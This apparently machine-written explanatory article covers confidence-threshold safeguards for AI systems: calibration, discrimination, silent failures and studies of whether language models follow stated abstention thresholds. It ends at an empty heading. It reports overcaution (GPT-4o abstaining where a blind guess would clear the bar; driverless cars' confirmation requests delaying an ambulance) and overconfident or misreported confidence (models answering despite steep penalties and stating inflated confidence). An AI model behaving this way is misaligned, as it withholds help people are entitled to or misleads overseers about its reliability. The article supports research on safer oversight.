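# Guardrails conditioned on a model's own confidence, and how they fail when that confidence is wrong

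## What a confidence-based safeguard is

A confidence-based safeguard is a rule that triggers a protective action when an AI system's own confidence falls below a set level. Confidence here means a number, usually between 0 and 1, that should track how likely the system's output is to be correct. The protective action may be to decline to answer, call in a person, consult a stronger model or block the output. Cloud providers, hospitals and AI companies run such safeguards. They are attractive partly for economic reasons, since AI systems still make mistakes, people cannot check every output, and a confidence number is supposed to show which outputs need checking.

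The idea is much older than language models. *Reading Calibrated Uncertainty from Language Model Trajectories* (2026) traces it to Chow's 1970 work on classifiers that can abstain. Its weakness is that the confidence score meant to reveal an error usually comes from the same system that made the error. When a wrong answer has high confidence, the safeguard does nothing.

### Signal, threshold, fallback

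A confidence-based safeguard has three parts: a signal that supplies the confidence number, a threshold below which the safeguard triggers, and a fallback that happens when it does. *A Call to Reflect on Evaluation Practices for Failure Detection* (Jaeger, Lüth and colleagues, 2022) gives the rule for image classifiers. The system returns its prediction for an input $x$ if the confidence score $g(x)$ is at or above the threshold $\tau$, and withholds it otherwise. An accepted case is one at or above the threshold, so the system acts on it without the fallback. Deferral means passing a case to a person or another system instead of deciding it.

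Amazon's cloud business, AWS, sells a product in which all three parts are visible. *Automated Reasoning checks concepts* describes a service that tests a chatbot's answers against a company's written rules, such as a rule that full-time staff with more than 12 months of service qualify for parental leave. Several language models independently translate the question and answer into formal logic, and a solver checks the translation against the rules. The signal is the percentage of models whose translations mean the same thing. The customer sets the threshold between 0 and 1. The fallback is to abstain. Below the threshold, the service returns the label TRANSLATION_AMBIGUOUS with the competing readings and gives no verdict on them.

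The solver's logic is sound, but AWS warns that the translation step can contain errors, and agreement among the translating models does not rule them out. If an employee writes "2 years" and every model enters 2 where the rule expects months, the confidence score is 1.0, but the solver checks the wrong number.

Low confidence is only one reason to abstain. *Know Your Limits*, a survey of abstention in language models by Wen, Yao and colleagues, also lists questions that nobody could answer and requests that conflict with human values, and notes that confidence scores capture those two poorly.

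In breast-cancer screening, the fallback is a radiologist. *Combining the strengths of radiologists and AI for breast cancer screening* (Leibig, Brehmer and colleagues, 2022) proposes that software assess the mammograms it is highly certain about and refer the rest. *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening* (Eisemann, Bunk and colleagues, 2025) describes a study in which twelve German screening sites used a commercial system built on this idea between July 2021 and February 2023. The software tags clearly unsuspicious examinations as normal, raises an alert if a radiologist passes over a highly suspicious one, and makes no prediction on those in between.

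A safeguard can also send uncertain cases to a stronger model instead of a person. *JEV-as-a-Judge* (Li, Miao and colleagues, 2026) studied JEV, a cheap commercial model that judges other models' answers and returns only a verdict with a probability for each possible label. The highest probability is used as JEV's confidence, and if it falls below a threshold, the case goes to GPT-6 Astra, an OpenAI reasoning model that costs 277 times as much per judgment. With a threshold fixed in advance, this system sent 31% of 1,610 comparisons to GPT-6, scored 0.9 points higher than GPT-6 alone, and cost 41% as much.

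The bluntest fallback is to block the response. AWS's *Use contextual grounding check to filter hallucinations in responses* describes a filter that scores each chatbot response on how well a reference text supports it and how relevant it is to the question. If the customer sets both thresholds at 0.7, the filter blocks any response that scores below 0.7 on either measure, and the user sees a stock message instead. The filter relies on its own scores, which may not match the confidence of the model that wrote the response.

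### Who applies the rule

In each of these systems, software outside the model compares the number with the threshold. Other safeguards rely on the model to judge its own uncertainty and decide when to act on it. Anthropic trains Claude to ask clarifying questions when a task is ambiguous. Its *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) found that, across 500,000 sessions, its coding agent, Claude Code, asked for clarification more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest. Anthropic takes this as a sign of some calibration but cautions that the agent may not be stopping at the right moments. About 35% of the stops offered the user a choice between approaches, and 12% requested missing credentials or access, which has little to do with doubt.

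The two arrangements fail differently. Outside software applies its threshold every time, but it cannot correct a bad confidence signal. A model that follows its own rule can have an equally bad signal, and it may also continue when its confidence is too low. In that arrangement, the operator can log only the questions the model asked, not a confidence score. Claude Code also has a third kind of protection, which by default requires the user to approve each action. This requirement does not depend on the model's confidence, so overconfidence cannot disable it.

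### Two ways for a signal to be good

Calibration is agreement between stated confidence and the observed share of correct answers. Of 100 answers given at confidence 0.8, about 80 should be right. The usual summary is expected calibration error (ECE). One sorts the answers into bins by confidence, takes the gap in each bin between average confidence and the share correct, and averages the gaps, weighting each bin by its size:

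$$\mathrm{ECE} = \sum_b \frac{n_b}{N}\,\bigl|\mathrm{accuracy}_b - \mathrm{confidence}_b\bigr|$$

where $n_b$ is the number of answers in bin $b$ and $N$ the total. *Beyond Benchmark Scores* (2026), an audit of models that screen chest X-rays for tuberculosis, uses 15 bins of equal width. Untreated models can be far off. *Calibrated Deferral Routing for Cost-Efficient Guardrails* tested 18 models that screen text for harmful content and found errors between 6% and 28%, which statistical correction after training brought below 2.5% in most cases.

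Discrimination is how well confidence ranks correct answers above wrong ones. The usual measure is AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen correct answer has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, counting ties as half. Random ranking scores 0.5 and perfect ranking scores 1.

A confidence signal can be well calibrated without separating correct answers from wrong ones, and it can separate them while being poorly calibrated. Suppose a model answers 800 of 1,000 requests correctly and attaches a confidence of 0.8 to every answer. Its ECE is zero, but its AUROC is 0.5 because every comparison is a tie. The signal is useless as a trigger for a safeguard, since any threshold up to 0.8 defers nothing and any higher threshold defers everything. If the same model instead attaches 0.99 to its correct answers and 0.95 to its wrong ones, it is badly calibrated, with an average confidence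 of about 0.98 against an accuracy of 80%, but a threshold of 0.97 defers every error and nothing else. *Goodness-of-Fit Tests and Calibration Machine-Learning Algorithms for Logistic Regression with Sparse Data* (2026) describes a medical example of this second case, in which a model ranks patients correctly by risk but consistently overstates how ill they are likely to become.

So a safeguard's ability to pick out errors depends on discrimination, which some calibration corrections don't change. For example, temperature scaling divides a model's raw scores by a constant, which leaves the order of cases unchanged on yes-or-no decisions. Calibration is still useful because it lets an operator read an expected error rate from the confidence numbers and choose a threshold based on the consequences of errors and deferrals.

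Two quantities describe the effect of a threshold: coverage, the share of cases accepted, and selective risk, the error rate among those cases. *Aligning Language Models with Selective Prediction* (2026) defines both formally and notes that they usually trade off, so moving the threshold traces a risk-coverage curve. Expected calibration error (ECE) cannot replace selective risk because it averages over the whole confidence range, while an operator needs to know the error rate at one particular threshold. *Entropy Alone is Insufficient for Safe Selective Prediction in LLMs* (2026) does not use ECE for this reason.

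At a threshold of 0.9, JEV would accept 3,744 of 4,850 test judgments, a coverage of 77%, and be right on 94.7% of them, a selective risk of 5.3%. The true risk is probably lower, because some test labels were wrong. When Li and colleagues had a person recheck a subset of the fact-checking items, the evidence did not support the labels on 24 of the 26 items that both JEV and GPT-6 had supposedly missed. GPT-6 scored 94.4% on the cases JEV accepted, so deferring them to GPT-6 would have gained nothing. On the cases below the threshold, GPT-6 was right 75.0% of the time and JEV 67.7%, so deferring those would have reduced errors but still left a quarter of the judgments wrong.

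The same signal failed on different material. Li and colleagues also had JEV check 200 general chatbot responses for false claims, with no reference text to compare them against. It matched the human labels 53.5% of the time, though its average confidence was 0.91. Its AUROC was 0.498, about chance level, so no confidence threshold would make the signal useful.

### Silent failure

Suppose a model gets 200 of 1,000 requests wrong, and two companies build different safeguards around it.

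| | System A | System B |
|---|---|---|
| Deferred requests | 250 | 60 |
| Wrong answers among them | 170 | 20 |
| Accepted requests | 750 | 940 |
| Wrong answers among them | 30 | 180 |
| Coverage | 75% | 94% |
| Selective risk | 4% | 19.1% |

System B's safeguard prevents few errors. Switching it off would raise the error rate only from 19.1% to 20%. An operator who sees only the deferral rate will still prefer system B, because it refers 6% of requests to people instead of 25% and so looks more capable. When the AUROC is calculated using only which side of the threshold each request fell on, it is 0.875 for system A and 0.525 for system B.

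The 180 wrong answers are silent failures, which are errors on accepted cases that don't show up in the quantities the operator watches. Whether a failure is silent therefore depends on what the operator watches. If system B had given its accepted answers a calibrated confidence of 0.81, anyone who looked at the average would have known that about one in five was wrong, but not which ones. If it had given them 0.95, the confidence log would also have looked healthy, and only checking the answers themselves would have revealed the problem. Jaeger and colleagues use "silent failures" in much this sense, for errors that a confidence score does not filter out, and recommend using the area under the risk-coverage curve to measure how often they occur.

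Silent failures are hard to count in the field because they can be counted only after someone notices them. *When Errors Become Narratives* (2026) catalogued failures in one working system of AI agents (about 40 jobs over eight weeks) where the status indicators stayed green while something was broken. The catalogue covered all kinds of silent failures, not only those of confidence signals. People looking at the system from the user's side discovered 70% of the catalogued failures, though that share may be partly due to an unusually attentive operator.

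The German mammography study avoided this difficulty because radiologists still read the examinations that the software had tagged normal. Among women whose radiologists used the tool, they found 20 cancers in 154,891 such examinations, or about one in 7,700. If the tag had been final, those 20 women would have received a normal result, and the screening records would not have shown the mistake. Eisemann and colleagues estimated that cancer detection in that scenario would still have been 16.7% higher than without AI, because the software's alerts on suspicious images caught more cancers than its normal tags missed. Producing this estimate required radiologists to read the examinations that the tag was meant to spare them.

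Even 20 may be an undercount. Radiologists spent a median of 16 seconds on examinations tagged normal and 30 seconds on those without a tag. In the comparison group, where the tags were hidden from them, they found 25 cancers among 107,164 examinations tagged normal, nearly twice the rate in the group that could see the tags. Radiologists may read less carefully when they see the word "normal", but the numbers are small and radiologists chose when to use the tool, so chance or selection could also explain the gap.

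By contrast, people notice excessive deferral immediately. When a power cut hit nearly a third of San Francisco in December 2025, Waymo's driverless cars encountered thousands of dead traffic lights. The cars treat a dead light as a four-way stop, but sometimes request a confirmation check first. According to Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025), a surge of these requests created a backlog, and the delayed responses added to existing congestion. SFCTA, the county's transportation authority, reported from a public hearing that at least three of the cars had hindered emergency services and that an ambulance had lost 40 minutes. Waymo apologised and began giving the cars more information about outages so that they would drive "more decisively".

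ChatGPT has a milder safeguard of this kind. OpenAI's *Our approach to age prediction* (2026) explains that when the company is not confident of a user's age, it defaults to a more restricted experience. Adults restricted by mistake can verify their age with a selfie, and TechRadar's *ChatGPT’s new age-detection feature is misfiring* covers their complaints. Minors whom the system mistakes for adults have little reason to report the error.

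Complaints therefore push operators to reduce deferrals, and the quickest way to do that is to lower the threshold. Whether that is safe depends on errors that draw no complaints. A company that moved from system A to system B would cut its deferrals by three quarters but let through six times as many wrong answers. AWS advises customers who see too many ambiguous results to improve the descriptions that the translating models work from rather than lower the threshold, because lowering it raises the risk of incorrect validations.

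## Setting the threshold, and whether models keep to it

The right threshold depends on how much an error costs compared with a deferral. Moon (2026), in *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance*, credits the rule for setting it to Chow's 1970 work. Suppose an error costs $L$, a deferral costs $c$, and a correct action costs nothing. If the system's output is correct with probability $p$, acting on it costs $(1-p)L$ on average, while deferring costs $c$ whatever $p$ is. Acting is cheaper when

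$$(1-p)L < c, \quad\text{that is, when}\quad p > 1 - \frac{c}{L}.$$

If a wrong payment costs a company 100 and a clerk's check costs 5, the threshold is 1 − 5/100 = 0.95. Only the ratio matters, so costs of 1,000 and 50 give the same threshold.

The penalty for deferring has to include the fallback's mistakes. In the JEV system described above, the stronger model still got a quarter of the deferred judgments wrong. If each of those errors also carries a penalty of 100, deferring carries an average penalty of at least 25, and the threshold drops to 0.75 or lower. Once the penalty for deferring is as large as the penalty for an error, the system should never defer.

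A given threshold is also right for only one balance between the harm of a wrong answer and the harm of not answering. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026) point out in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* that an invented expansion of an acronym does less harm than a false claim about an elevator's capacity limit. A chatbot that handles both kinds of question needs more than one threshold, or a way to adjust its threshold to the stakes of each question.

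### When the confidence is wrong

The rule works only if $p$ is the true probability. Suppose a system is correct 80% of the time when it reports 0.97. It acts, because 0.97 is above the threshold of 0.95. If 0.97 were accurate, acting would cost 0.03 × 100 = 3 on average, less than the 5 for a deferral. The real average is 0.20 × 100 = 20. Over 1,000 such cases, the company would expect acting to cost 2,000 less than deferring, but it would cost 15,000 more.

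Underconfidence does less harm than overconfidence, because deferring an output that was certain to be correct loses 5, while acting on one that was certain to be wrong loses 95. The remedy for both is to check how often a sample of answers is correct at each confidence score, then relabel the scores to match. If answers scored 0.97 are correct only 80% of the time, they are relabeled 0.80, and the same rule then defers them.

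Relabelling can't rescue a signal that doesn't separate correct answers from wrong ones. Suppose confidence has the same distribution for both. Any threshold then accepts the same share $a$ of the correct answers as of the wrong ones. If the overall error rate is $e$, the selective risk is

$$\frac{a\,e}{a\,e + a\,(1-e)} = e,$$

which does not depend on the threshold. For a model that gets 200 of 1,000 requests wrong, a threshold that accepts 60% of requests leaves 120 errors among 600 answers, which is still 20%. Deferring requests at random would do just as well. The only sensible choices are to defer everything or nothing, and with costs of 100 and 5 the operator should defer everything if the error rate is above 5%.

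An AUROC of 0.5 usually means the signal is useless in this way, but a signal could also be informative in one part of its range and misleading in another, with the two effects cancelling out in the AUROC. The risk-coverage curve would show this.

### The rule as a scoring system

The cost rule can also serve as a way to grade tests. *Why language models hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) proposes stating a threshold $t$ in the instructions for each question. A correct answer earns 1 point, "I don't know" earns 0, and a wrong answer loses $t/(1-t)$ points. The expected score for answering is

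$$p - (1-p)\frac{t}{1-t} = \frac{p-t}{1-t},$$

which is positive exactly when $p$ is greater than $t$. A threshold of 0.5 gives a penalty of 1, 0.75 gives 3 (the 2025 paper misprints it as 2), and 0.9 gives 9. The company in the example above has a threshold of 0.95 and so a penalty of 19. Compared with deferring, a correct payment saves it 5 and a wrong one loses it 95, which is 19 times as much.

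The proposal is a response to how most tests are scored, with zero for both a wrong answer and "I don't know". A guess can therefore never score worse than an abstention, and Kalai and colleagues argue that this rewards models for guessing. Their 2026 article mostly uses an equivalent version of the proposal, in which a correct answer earns 1 point, abstaining earns $t$ and a wrong answer earns 0.

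If models followed such instructions, an operator could set a threshold by writing a sentence in the prompt. The model would supply the signal, apply the threshold and carry out the fallback. For this to work, the model has to abstain when its confidence is low and move its cut-off when the stakes change.

### Whether low confidence makes a model abstain

Kumaran, Daw and colleagues (2026), in *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior*, ran a four-phase experiment on GPT-4o (OpenAI, 2024) and three open-weight models, Gemma 3 27B, DeepSeek 671B and Qwen 80B. They used 1,000 factual questions with four answer options each. In Phase 1, the models had to pick one of the four, and the researchers measured each model's confidence as the temperature-scaled probability it gave to its chosen option. Phase 2 repeated the questions with abstention as a fifth option and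 added a warning that some questions might have no correct answer, although all of them had one.

GPT-4o abstained on 56.6% of the questions in Phase 2, and its confidence in Phase 1 predicted which ones. A 0.1 increase in confidence lowered the probability of abstaining by about 12 percentage points. GPT-4o was equally likely to answer or abstain at a confidence of about 0.77. Confidence had about ten times as much influence as the difficulty of the question, its topic and wording, or the availability of relevant text on Wikipedia.

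Yet these abstentions raised accuracy on the answered questions only from 63.7% to 69.1%. GPT-4o gave 637 correct answers in Phase 1 and 300 in Phase 2, so it probably could have correctly answered about 60% of the 566 questions it declined. The reason seems to be that its cut-off was soft. It declined many questions with confidence well above 0.77 and answered many well below it. Kumaran and colleagues report an AUROC of 0.90 for the confidence scores, so answering only the most confident 43% of questions would probably have left far fewer errors.

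Phase 3 tested whether confidence causes abstention or merely accompanies it. The researchers used Gemma because they could edit its internal activations. They took the average activations on 25 high-confidence questions, subtracted the average on 25 low-confidence ones, and then added or subtracted this difference while the model worked through 500 other questions. Without editing, Gemma abstained on 28.2% of them. The strongest push towards low confidence raised this to 66.5%, and the strongest push towards high confidence lowered it to 7.0%. At that high-confidence setting, 46% of the answers Gemma gave were wrong.

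The edit may have changed more than confidence, though. Kumaran and colleagues chose the high- and low-confidence questions by the gap between the model's probability for its best option and its probability for abstaining, so the edit could also have pushed the model directly towards or away from abstaining. A statistical analysis attributed 67% of the effect to shifts in confidence and 26% to a change in the decision rule, but its measure of confidence also included the probability of abstaining.

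### Whether the cut-off moves with the stakes

A model that holds back its least confident answers may still ignore the threshold it has been given. In Phase 4, Kumaran and colleagues told the models to answer only if they were more than T% confident and otherwise to choose an option that requested advice from an all-knowing model. They varied T from 0 to 100. GPT-4o abstained more as T rose, but its cut-off was in the wrong place. The fitted model puts the instructed threshold at which it was equally likely to answer or abstain at

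$$T = 1.80 \times \text{confidence} - 97.6,$$

with both quantities in per cent. At 80% confidence this gives about 46%, so GPT-4o usually abstained when told to answer above 60%, although its confidence was well above that. Even at 100% confidence the formula gives only 82%. An operator who asked for a threshold of 95% would see GPT-4o decline most of the questions it was surest of. It was also too cautious at the other end. Moon notes that it abstained on 47% of questions at a threshold of 10%, which a blind guess among four options would clear.

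A model that followed the instruction exactly would have a slope of 1 in this formula. DeepSeek came close at 1.05, while Qwen had 1.49 and Gemma 0.66. The fitted cut-off also differed between models, so the same instruction would produce a different threshold in each.

Newer models have erred in the opposite direction. Kalai and colleagues gave 4,326 factual questions to Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5, with thresholds of 0, 0.5, 0.75 and 0.9 stated in the prompt. The models abstained more at higher thresholds, but not enough. At 0.75 and 0.9 all four scored lower than they would have by abstaining on every question.

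In *Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?*, Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) found that models made almost no adjustment to how often they abstained as the penalty for a wrong answer changed. They tested ten models, including GPT-5 mini, Gemini 3 Flash and DeepSeek V3.2, on school mathematics, graduate-level science and Humanity's Last Exam, a collection of very hard expert questions. The prompt set the scoring at 1 point for a correct answer, 0 for abstaining and a penalty between 0 and 100 for a wrong answer. At a penalty of 100, answering has a higher expected score than abstaining only if confidence is above 100/101, or about 0.99, but the models still answered almost every question.

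The models answered even when they reported serious doubt. On Humanity's Last Exam, GPT-5 mini stated an average confidence of 0.67. When the penalty for a wrong answer was 10 or more, it should have answered only if its confidence was at least 0.91, but its decisions matched its stated confidence only 26% of the time. Telling the models to use their confidence when deciding whether to answer made hardly any difference.

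Penalties may be the wrong way to set the threshold. In *I-CALM*, Zong, Li and colleagues (2026) tested a prompt that asks for a confidence score, states the points for each outcome and adds five principles, such as not making assumptions without evidence. Whenever a model abstained, they made it give its best guess to see whether abstaining had prevented an error or withheld a correct answer. They also varied the points for GPT-5 mini on PopQA, a set of questions that includes many obscure facts. If a correct answer earns $\alpha$, a wrong one loses $\beta$ and an abstention earns $\gamma$, the cost rule is to answer when $p$ is above $(\beta+\gamma)/(\alpha+\beta)$. The second column of the table applies this formula, and the others give the measured results.

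| Points for correct / wrong / abstain | Threshold that maximises points | Error rate among answers given | Wrong answers withheld | Correct answers given |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| +1 / −1 / +0.4 | 0.70 | 41.8% | 48% | 90% |
| +100 / −1 / +0.4 | 0.01 | 44.5% | 40% | 94% |
| +1 / −100 / +0.4 | 0.99 | 42.5% | 47% | 91% |
| +1 / −1 / +40 | never answer | 28.5% | 78% | 68% |

Multiplying the penalty by 100 should have made GPT-5 mini decline nearly every question, but its behaviour barely changed. Multiplying the reward for abstaining by 100 had a large effect, but not large enough. With 40 points for abstaining and 1 for a correct answer, the model should have abstained every time, yet it still answered about two thirds of the questions it would have got right. The large reward seems to have worked as a general hint to be careful rather than as a value used to calculate whether to answer.

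Asking for a confidence score also affected whether the model answered. When Zong and colleagues removed that request from the full prompt, GPT-5 mini answered 25% of the questions instead of 56%. Its abstentions also became less selective, as the gap between the shares of wrong and correct answers withheld fell from 44 to 30 percentage points.

### The wording of the abstention option

Moon's November study separated the effect of the stated threshold from the effect of offering a way to abstain. It tested 12 versions of four small open models (3 to 8 billion parameters), taken from three stages of training. The prompts used Kalai and colleagues' wording, which tells the model to abstain if its probability of being correct is below $t$ and states the credit for abstaining. With $t$ at 0.75, the models abstained on 20% of questions on average. When Moon added one line telling them to reply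 with only an answer or "I abstain", the rate rose to 91%.

That figure is not evidence that the high threshold made the models cautious, because with the extra line in place, raising $t$ from 0.5 to 0.9 lowered abstention by 0.8 percentage points. Without the line, abstention fell by 5.5 points, so the models answered slightly more often when the instructions required more confidence. Depending on the model, decisions on between 1% and 40% of questions were also inconsistent with following the rule, such as declining at one threshold and answering at a higher one, unless the stated threshold itself changed the model's estimate of its chances of being right.

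Poor confidence estimates can't fully explain this, because Moon also ran a test that supplied the probability. The prompt showed a candidate answer, stated that it had, say, a 70% probability of being correct, gave the threshold and asked whether to submit the answer. On a scale where 0 means ignoring the threshold and 1 means following it exactly, the 12 models averaged 0.04. Some seem to have weighed their own view of the answer as well as the supplied probability. Two larger models, Qwen3-14B and Phi-4, scored 0.46 and 0.31. But when these two decided whether to submit their own answers, raising the threshold from 0.5 to 0.9 changed their abstention rates by only about 3 points.

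Training helped only partly. Moon trained a 7-billion-parameter model, OLMo 3, to answer or abstain correctly at thresholds of 0.5 and 0.9. At 0.3, a threshold not used in training, it answered 17% of questions, fewer than the 31% it answered at the stricter threshold of 0.5. At 0.75 it answered 1%, but this rose to more than 93% when Moon added a request to keep the reply to a few words. A version trained on four thresholds did answer less as the threshold rose, but the same request also made it answer when it would otherwise have abstained. An operator who tested only the original prompt would not have seen this effect.

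### Applying the threshold in software

An operator can avoid these problems by asking the model for its confidence and using software to compare that figure with the threshold. Wang and colleagues calculated how their ten models would have scored if each had followed the cost rule exactly, based on its stated confidence. On Humanity's Last Exam, every model would have scored higher at penalties of 10 or more. Adjusted for the size of the penalty, GPT-5 mini's score would have risen from −0.54 to −0.09, and GPT-5 nano's from −0.69 to almost zero.

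But all ten scores were still negative, and a model that abstained on every question would have scored zero. The software applied the threshold correctly, but the models' stated confidence was too high, as with the system that reports 0.97 and is right 80% of the time. Agreement between confidence and action is therefore not enough. Gemini 2.5 Flash's decisions matched its stated confidence 62% of the time, more than any other model's. Yet with the threshold in software it had the worst score of the ten, −0.46, because it was so often confident about wrong answers.

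Zong and colleagues compared a threshold on the model's stated confidence with the full I-CALM prompt, which lets the model decide for itself whether to answer. At equal coverage, GPT-5 mini's error rate among the answers given was 32.3% with the threshold and 35.5% with the prompt. The rates were nearly equal for Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, at 33.0% and 32.2%. Llama 3 8B, an older model, did worse with the threshold, at 57.1% against 51.5%. They report that I-CALM improved the quality of abstentions by 28.7% on average, but it fell by 8% for GPT-5 mini and rose by 16% for Gemini and 78% for Llama.

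In Moon's version, the models judged whether their own answers were true, and software used questions with known answers to convert those judgments into probabilities. The system answered 46% of questions at a threshold of 0.5, 17% at 0.75 and 4% at 0.9. Raising the threshold in such a system can't increase the share of questions answered. The system clearly outscored the models' own decisions with the "I abstain" line at 0.5, but the difference was small or uncertain at the higher thresholds.

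The result depended on where the known answers came from. When Moon fitted the conversion on TriviaQA, a set of trivia questions, and applied it to PopQA, the system answered 29% of questions at 0.75 and scored worse than if it had answered none. The confidence numbers therefore need checking on the kind of question the system will receive. A later section covers methods that turn such checks into statistical guarantees.

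### Why the studies disagree

Phases 2 and 3 of Kumaran and colleagues' experiment kept the stated stakes fixed and showed that a model is more likely to abstain when its confidence is low. Wang and colleagues varied the stakes and found that the decision to abstain hardly changed. A model with a fixed internal cut-off would produce both results, so these findings are compatible. The results do conflict on what happens when the prompt changes the threshold, but the experiments that tested this differ in several ways.

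| Study | How the prompt states the stakes | What abstaining means | Effect of higher stakes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kumaran and colleagues | Minimum confidence, from 0 to 100% | Choosing a numbered option that requests expert advice | More abstention, with the cut-off misplaced |
| Kalai and colleagues | Minimum confidence and matching credit for abstaining | Declining to answer | More abstention, but too little |
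| Wang and colleagues | Penalty for errors, from 0 to 100 | Declining to answer | Almost none |
| Zong and colleagues | Points for all three outcomes | Saying "I don't know" | Almost none for the penalty, large for the abstention reward |
| Moon | Minimum confidence and matching credit for abstaining | Declining, or replying "I abstain" | None, or slightly the wrong way |

The clearest comparison comes from Moon, who used the same instructions as Kalai and colleagues and also ran four of the small models on a revised version of the factual questions they had used. The large commercial models abstained more as the threshold rose, but none of the small ones detectably did between 0.75 and 0.9. This suggests that following a stated threshold takes a more capable model.

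Capability can't fully explain the difference, because GPT-5 mini and Gemini 3 Flash are far stronger than Moon's models and still ignored the penalties in Wang and colleagues' tests. Those prompts stated a penalty, from which a model has to work out the threshold, whereas Kumaran and colleagues stated the threshold directly. What happens after a model abstains may also matter. In Kumaran and colleagues' Phase 4, a model that abstained got help from another model that knew the answer, which is more attractive than leaving a question blank. Their models also had to reply with a single number without reasoning first, and the questions tested recall rather than difficult problem-solving. None of the studies varied all these features together, so it's unclear how much each one contributes.

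Kumaran and colleagues also chose models and prompts that produced abstentions. They left Llama 3.1 70B out of the analysis because it abstained on only 4% of questions in Phase 2. In Phase 4, the prompt that worked for GPT-4o led Gemma to abstain less than 5% of the time until the threshold reached 80%. They had another model write 20 paraphrases and used the one that led to the most abstention when the threshold was 100%. This selection is reasonable for studying how abstention works once it occurs, but an operator who writes a single prompt could easily end up with a version that fails. Their results on this point are consistent with Moon's.

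A high abstention rate is poor evidence that a model is following the threshold. A better test is to ask the model the same questions at several thresholds, check that it answers fewer of them as the threshold rises, and measure the error rate among its answers at each threshold.

### Coding agents that stop to ask

These experiments used test questions, mostly with short answers. In real work, an agent can stop halfway through a task to ask the user a question. Anthropic found that Claude Code asks for clarification more often on complex tasks, which fits the idea that low confidence leads to more questions. The agent's questions also increased faster with complexity than users' interruptions did.

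The pattern has other possible explanations. Complex tasks involve more decisions that are the user's to make, such as which of two workable designs to adopt, and an agent could be right to ask about these even if it was confident in its own work. Anthropic found that 21% of the agent's stops were to collect diagnostic information or test results, 13% were to clarify vague or incomplete requests, and 11% were to get approval before an action. Anthropic also says that product features such as Plan Mode may affect how often the agent asks. A Claude model sorted the stops into these categories, and privacy rules prevented staff from inspecting the underlying sessions by hand.

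Judging the agent's confidence would require knowing how often it was wrong when it did not stop. The closest available figure is that users supplied missing technical context or corrections in 32% of their interruptions. In some of those cases the agent had presumably carried on when it should have asked. But the figure leaves out problems that users did not notice while the agent was working.

The data also can't show whether Claude Code follows anything like the cost rule. Testing this would require comparing equally difficult tasks in which a mistake would do different amounts of damage, such as changing a test file or a live customer database. Anthropic grouped the clarification requests by complexity, which affects the chance of a mistake but not necessarily the damage it would do.

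Experienced users rely more on the agent's own judgment about when to stop. New users let Claude Code run without approving individual actions in about 20% of sessions, and by their 750th session they do so in more than 40%. Experienced users also interrupt more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users. But in sessions with full automatic approval, an overconfident mistake gets through unless the user is watching.

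## How language models report confidence, and how accurate the reports are

To get a confidence score that a guardrail can compare with a threshold, an operator can read the probabilities a language model computes for the words of its answer, ask the model to state how sure it is, or train a small classifier on the model's internal activations. These methods need different kinds of access to the model and fail in different ways.

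### Token probabilities

A language model writes text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Before writing each one, it computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary. For a multiple-choice question, the operator labels the options with letters, asks for only the letter, and reads the probability the model gave to the letter it chose.

Confidence is harder to measure for free-form answers, because the same claim can be worded in many ways. Suppose a model is 90% sure that the first US president was Washington, but splits this between "George Washington" (50%) and "Washington" (40%). Whichever it writes, the probability of those words understates its confidence in the claim. Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues (2022), in *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know*, avoided this problem by asking a second question. After the model proposes an answer, the operator shows it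 the question and that answer, asks whether the answer is true or false, and reads the probability of "true", which they called P(True). Moon asks this second question in a fresh chat and averages over both orders of the two options, so that a preference for one option's letter cancels out.

Reading the probabilities of the answer's tokens takes no extra computation, since the model has already computed them, and P(True) takes one more short call. Anyone who runs an open-weight model can read both, but customers of a closed model depend on what the provider exposes. Kumaran and colleagues could read GPT-4o's answer probabilities, but Li, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Last Step Matters*, tested only open-weight models because closed ones did not offer the full probability distributions they needed.

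Token probabilities measure how predictable the text is, and a false statement can be very predictable. Training can make this worse. Hathidara (2026), in *Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?*, trained a 7-billion-parameter agent, and its token probabilities became far more concentrated. In a text adventure and a simulated web shop, the trained agent was more likely to fail when its probabilities were more concentrated, with AUROCs of 0.40 and 0.43.

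### Stated confidence

The operator can also ask the model to state its confidence as a number from 0 to 100. This works with any model, closed or open, and uses a few extra tokens. But the model generates this number as text, like the rest of its answer, and nothing in that process forces the number to match the model's accuracy.

Confidence reporting can fail simply because the model gives no usable number. In Hathidara's web-shop tests, the untrained model wrote its confidence in the required format in only 8% of samples, and the software recorded a missing value as 0.5. A safeguard with a threshold of 0.7 would treat all those formatting errors as low confidence, while one with a threshold of 0.4 would let them all pass.

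When models do state their confidence as a number, it tends to be near the top of the scale. Moon found that the stated confidence of small open models was so close to the maximum that it was only weakly related to whether they abstained. Asking for the number in a different way may not help much. Li, Yu and colleagues compared three ways of getting a number from a research agent, including a separate call after each step, and all three predicted success poorly until the agent had nearly finished.

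### Probes

A probe is a simple classifier that reads a model's hidden state, the list of numbers inside the network at a given layer. Armstrong, Ayoobi and colleagues (2026), in *Correctness Is a Direction*, describe a version that takes very little compute. For each of 50 questions, they append the correct answer, run the model, and record the hidden state at one layer, usually about two thirds of the way through the network. They do the same with each wrong answer. For each question, they subtract the average state for the wrong answers from the state for the correct one, and they average these differences over the 50 questions to get a direction that runs from wrong towards right. A new answer's score is how far its hidden state lies along that direction.

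The preparation takes about 250 runs of the model, which is less than five minutes on a consumer graphics card for the small models tested. Each answer then needs one run and one multiplication of two lists of numbers. The score is not a probability, so an operator has to convert it to one using answers known to be right or wrong. The method also needs access to the model's activations, which customers of most closed models don't have.

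A probe learns whatever separates its training examples, which may not be correctness. When Armstrong and colleagues compared correct answers with no answer, the direction they found mostly detected whether there was an answer. Even a direction built from right and wrong answers may not work on other kinds of questions. The one they fitted on school science questions worked on similar exam subjects but failed on TruthfulQA, which tests for common misconceptions.

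An operator can also ask the model the same question several times and estimate its confidence from how much the answers agree. A later section covers this method.

### The early findings

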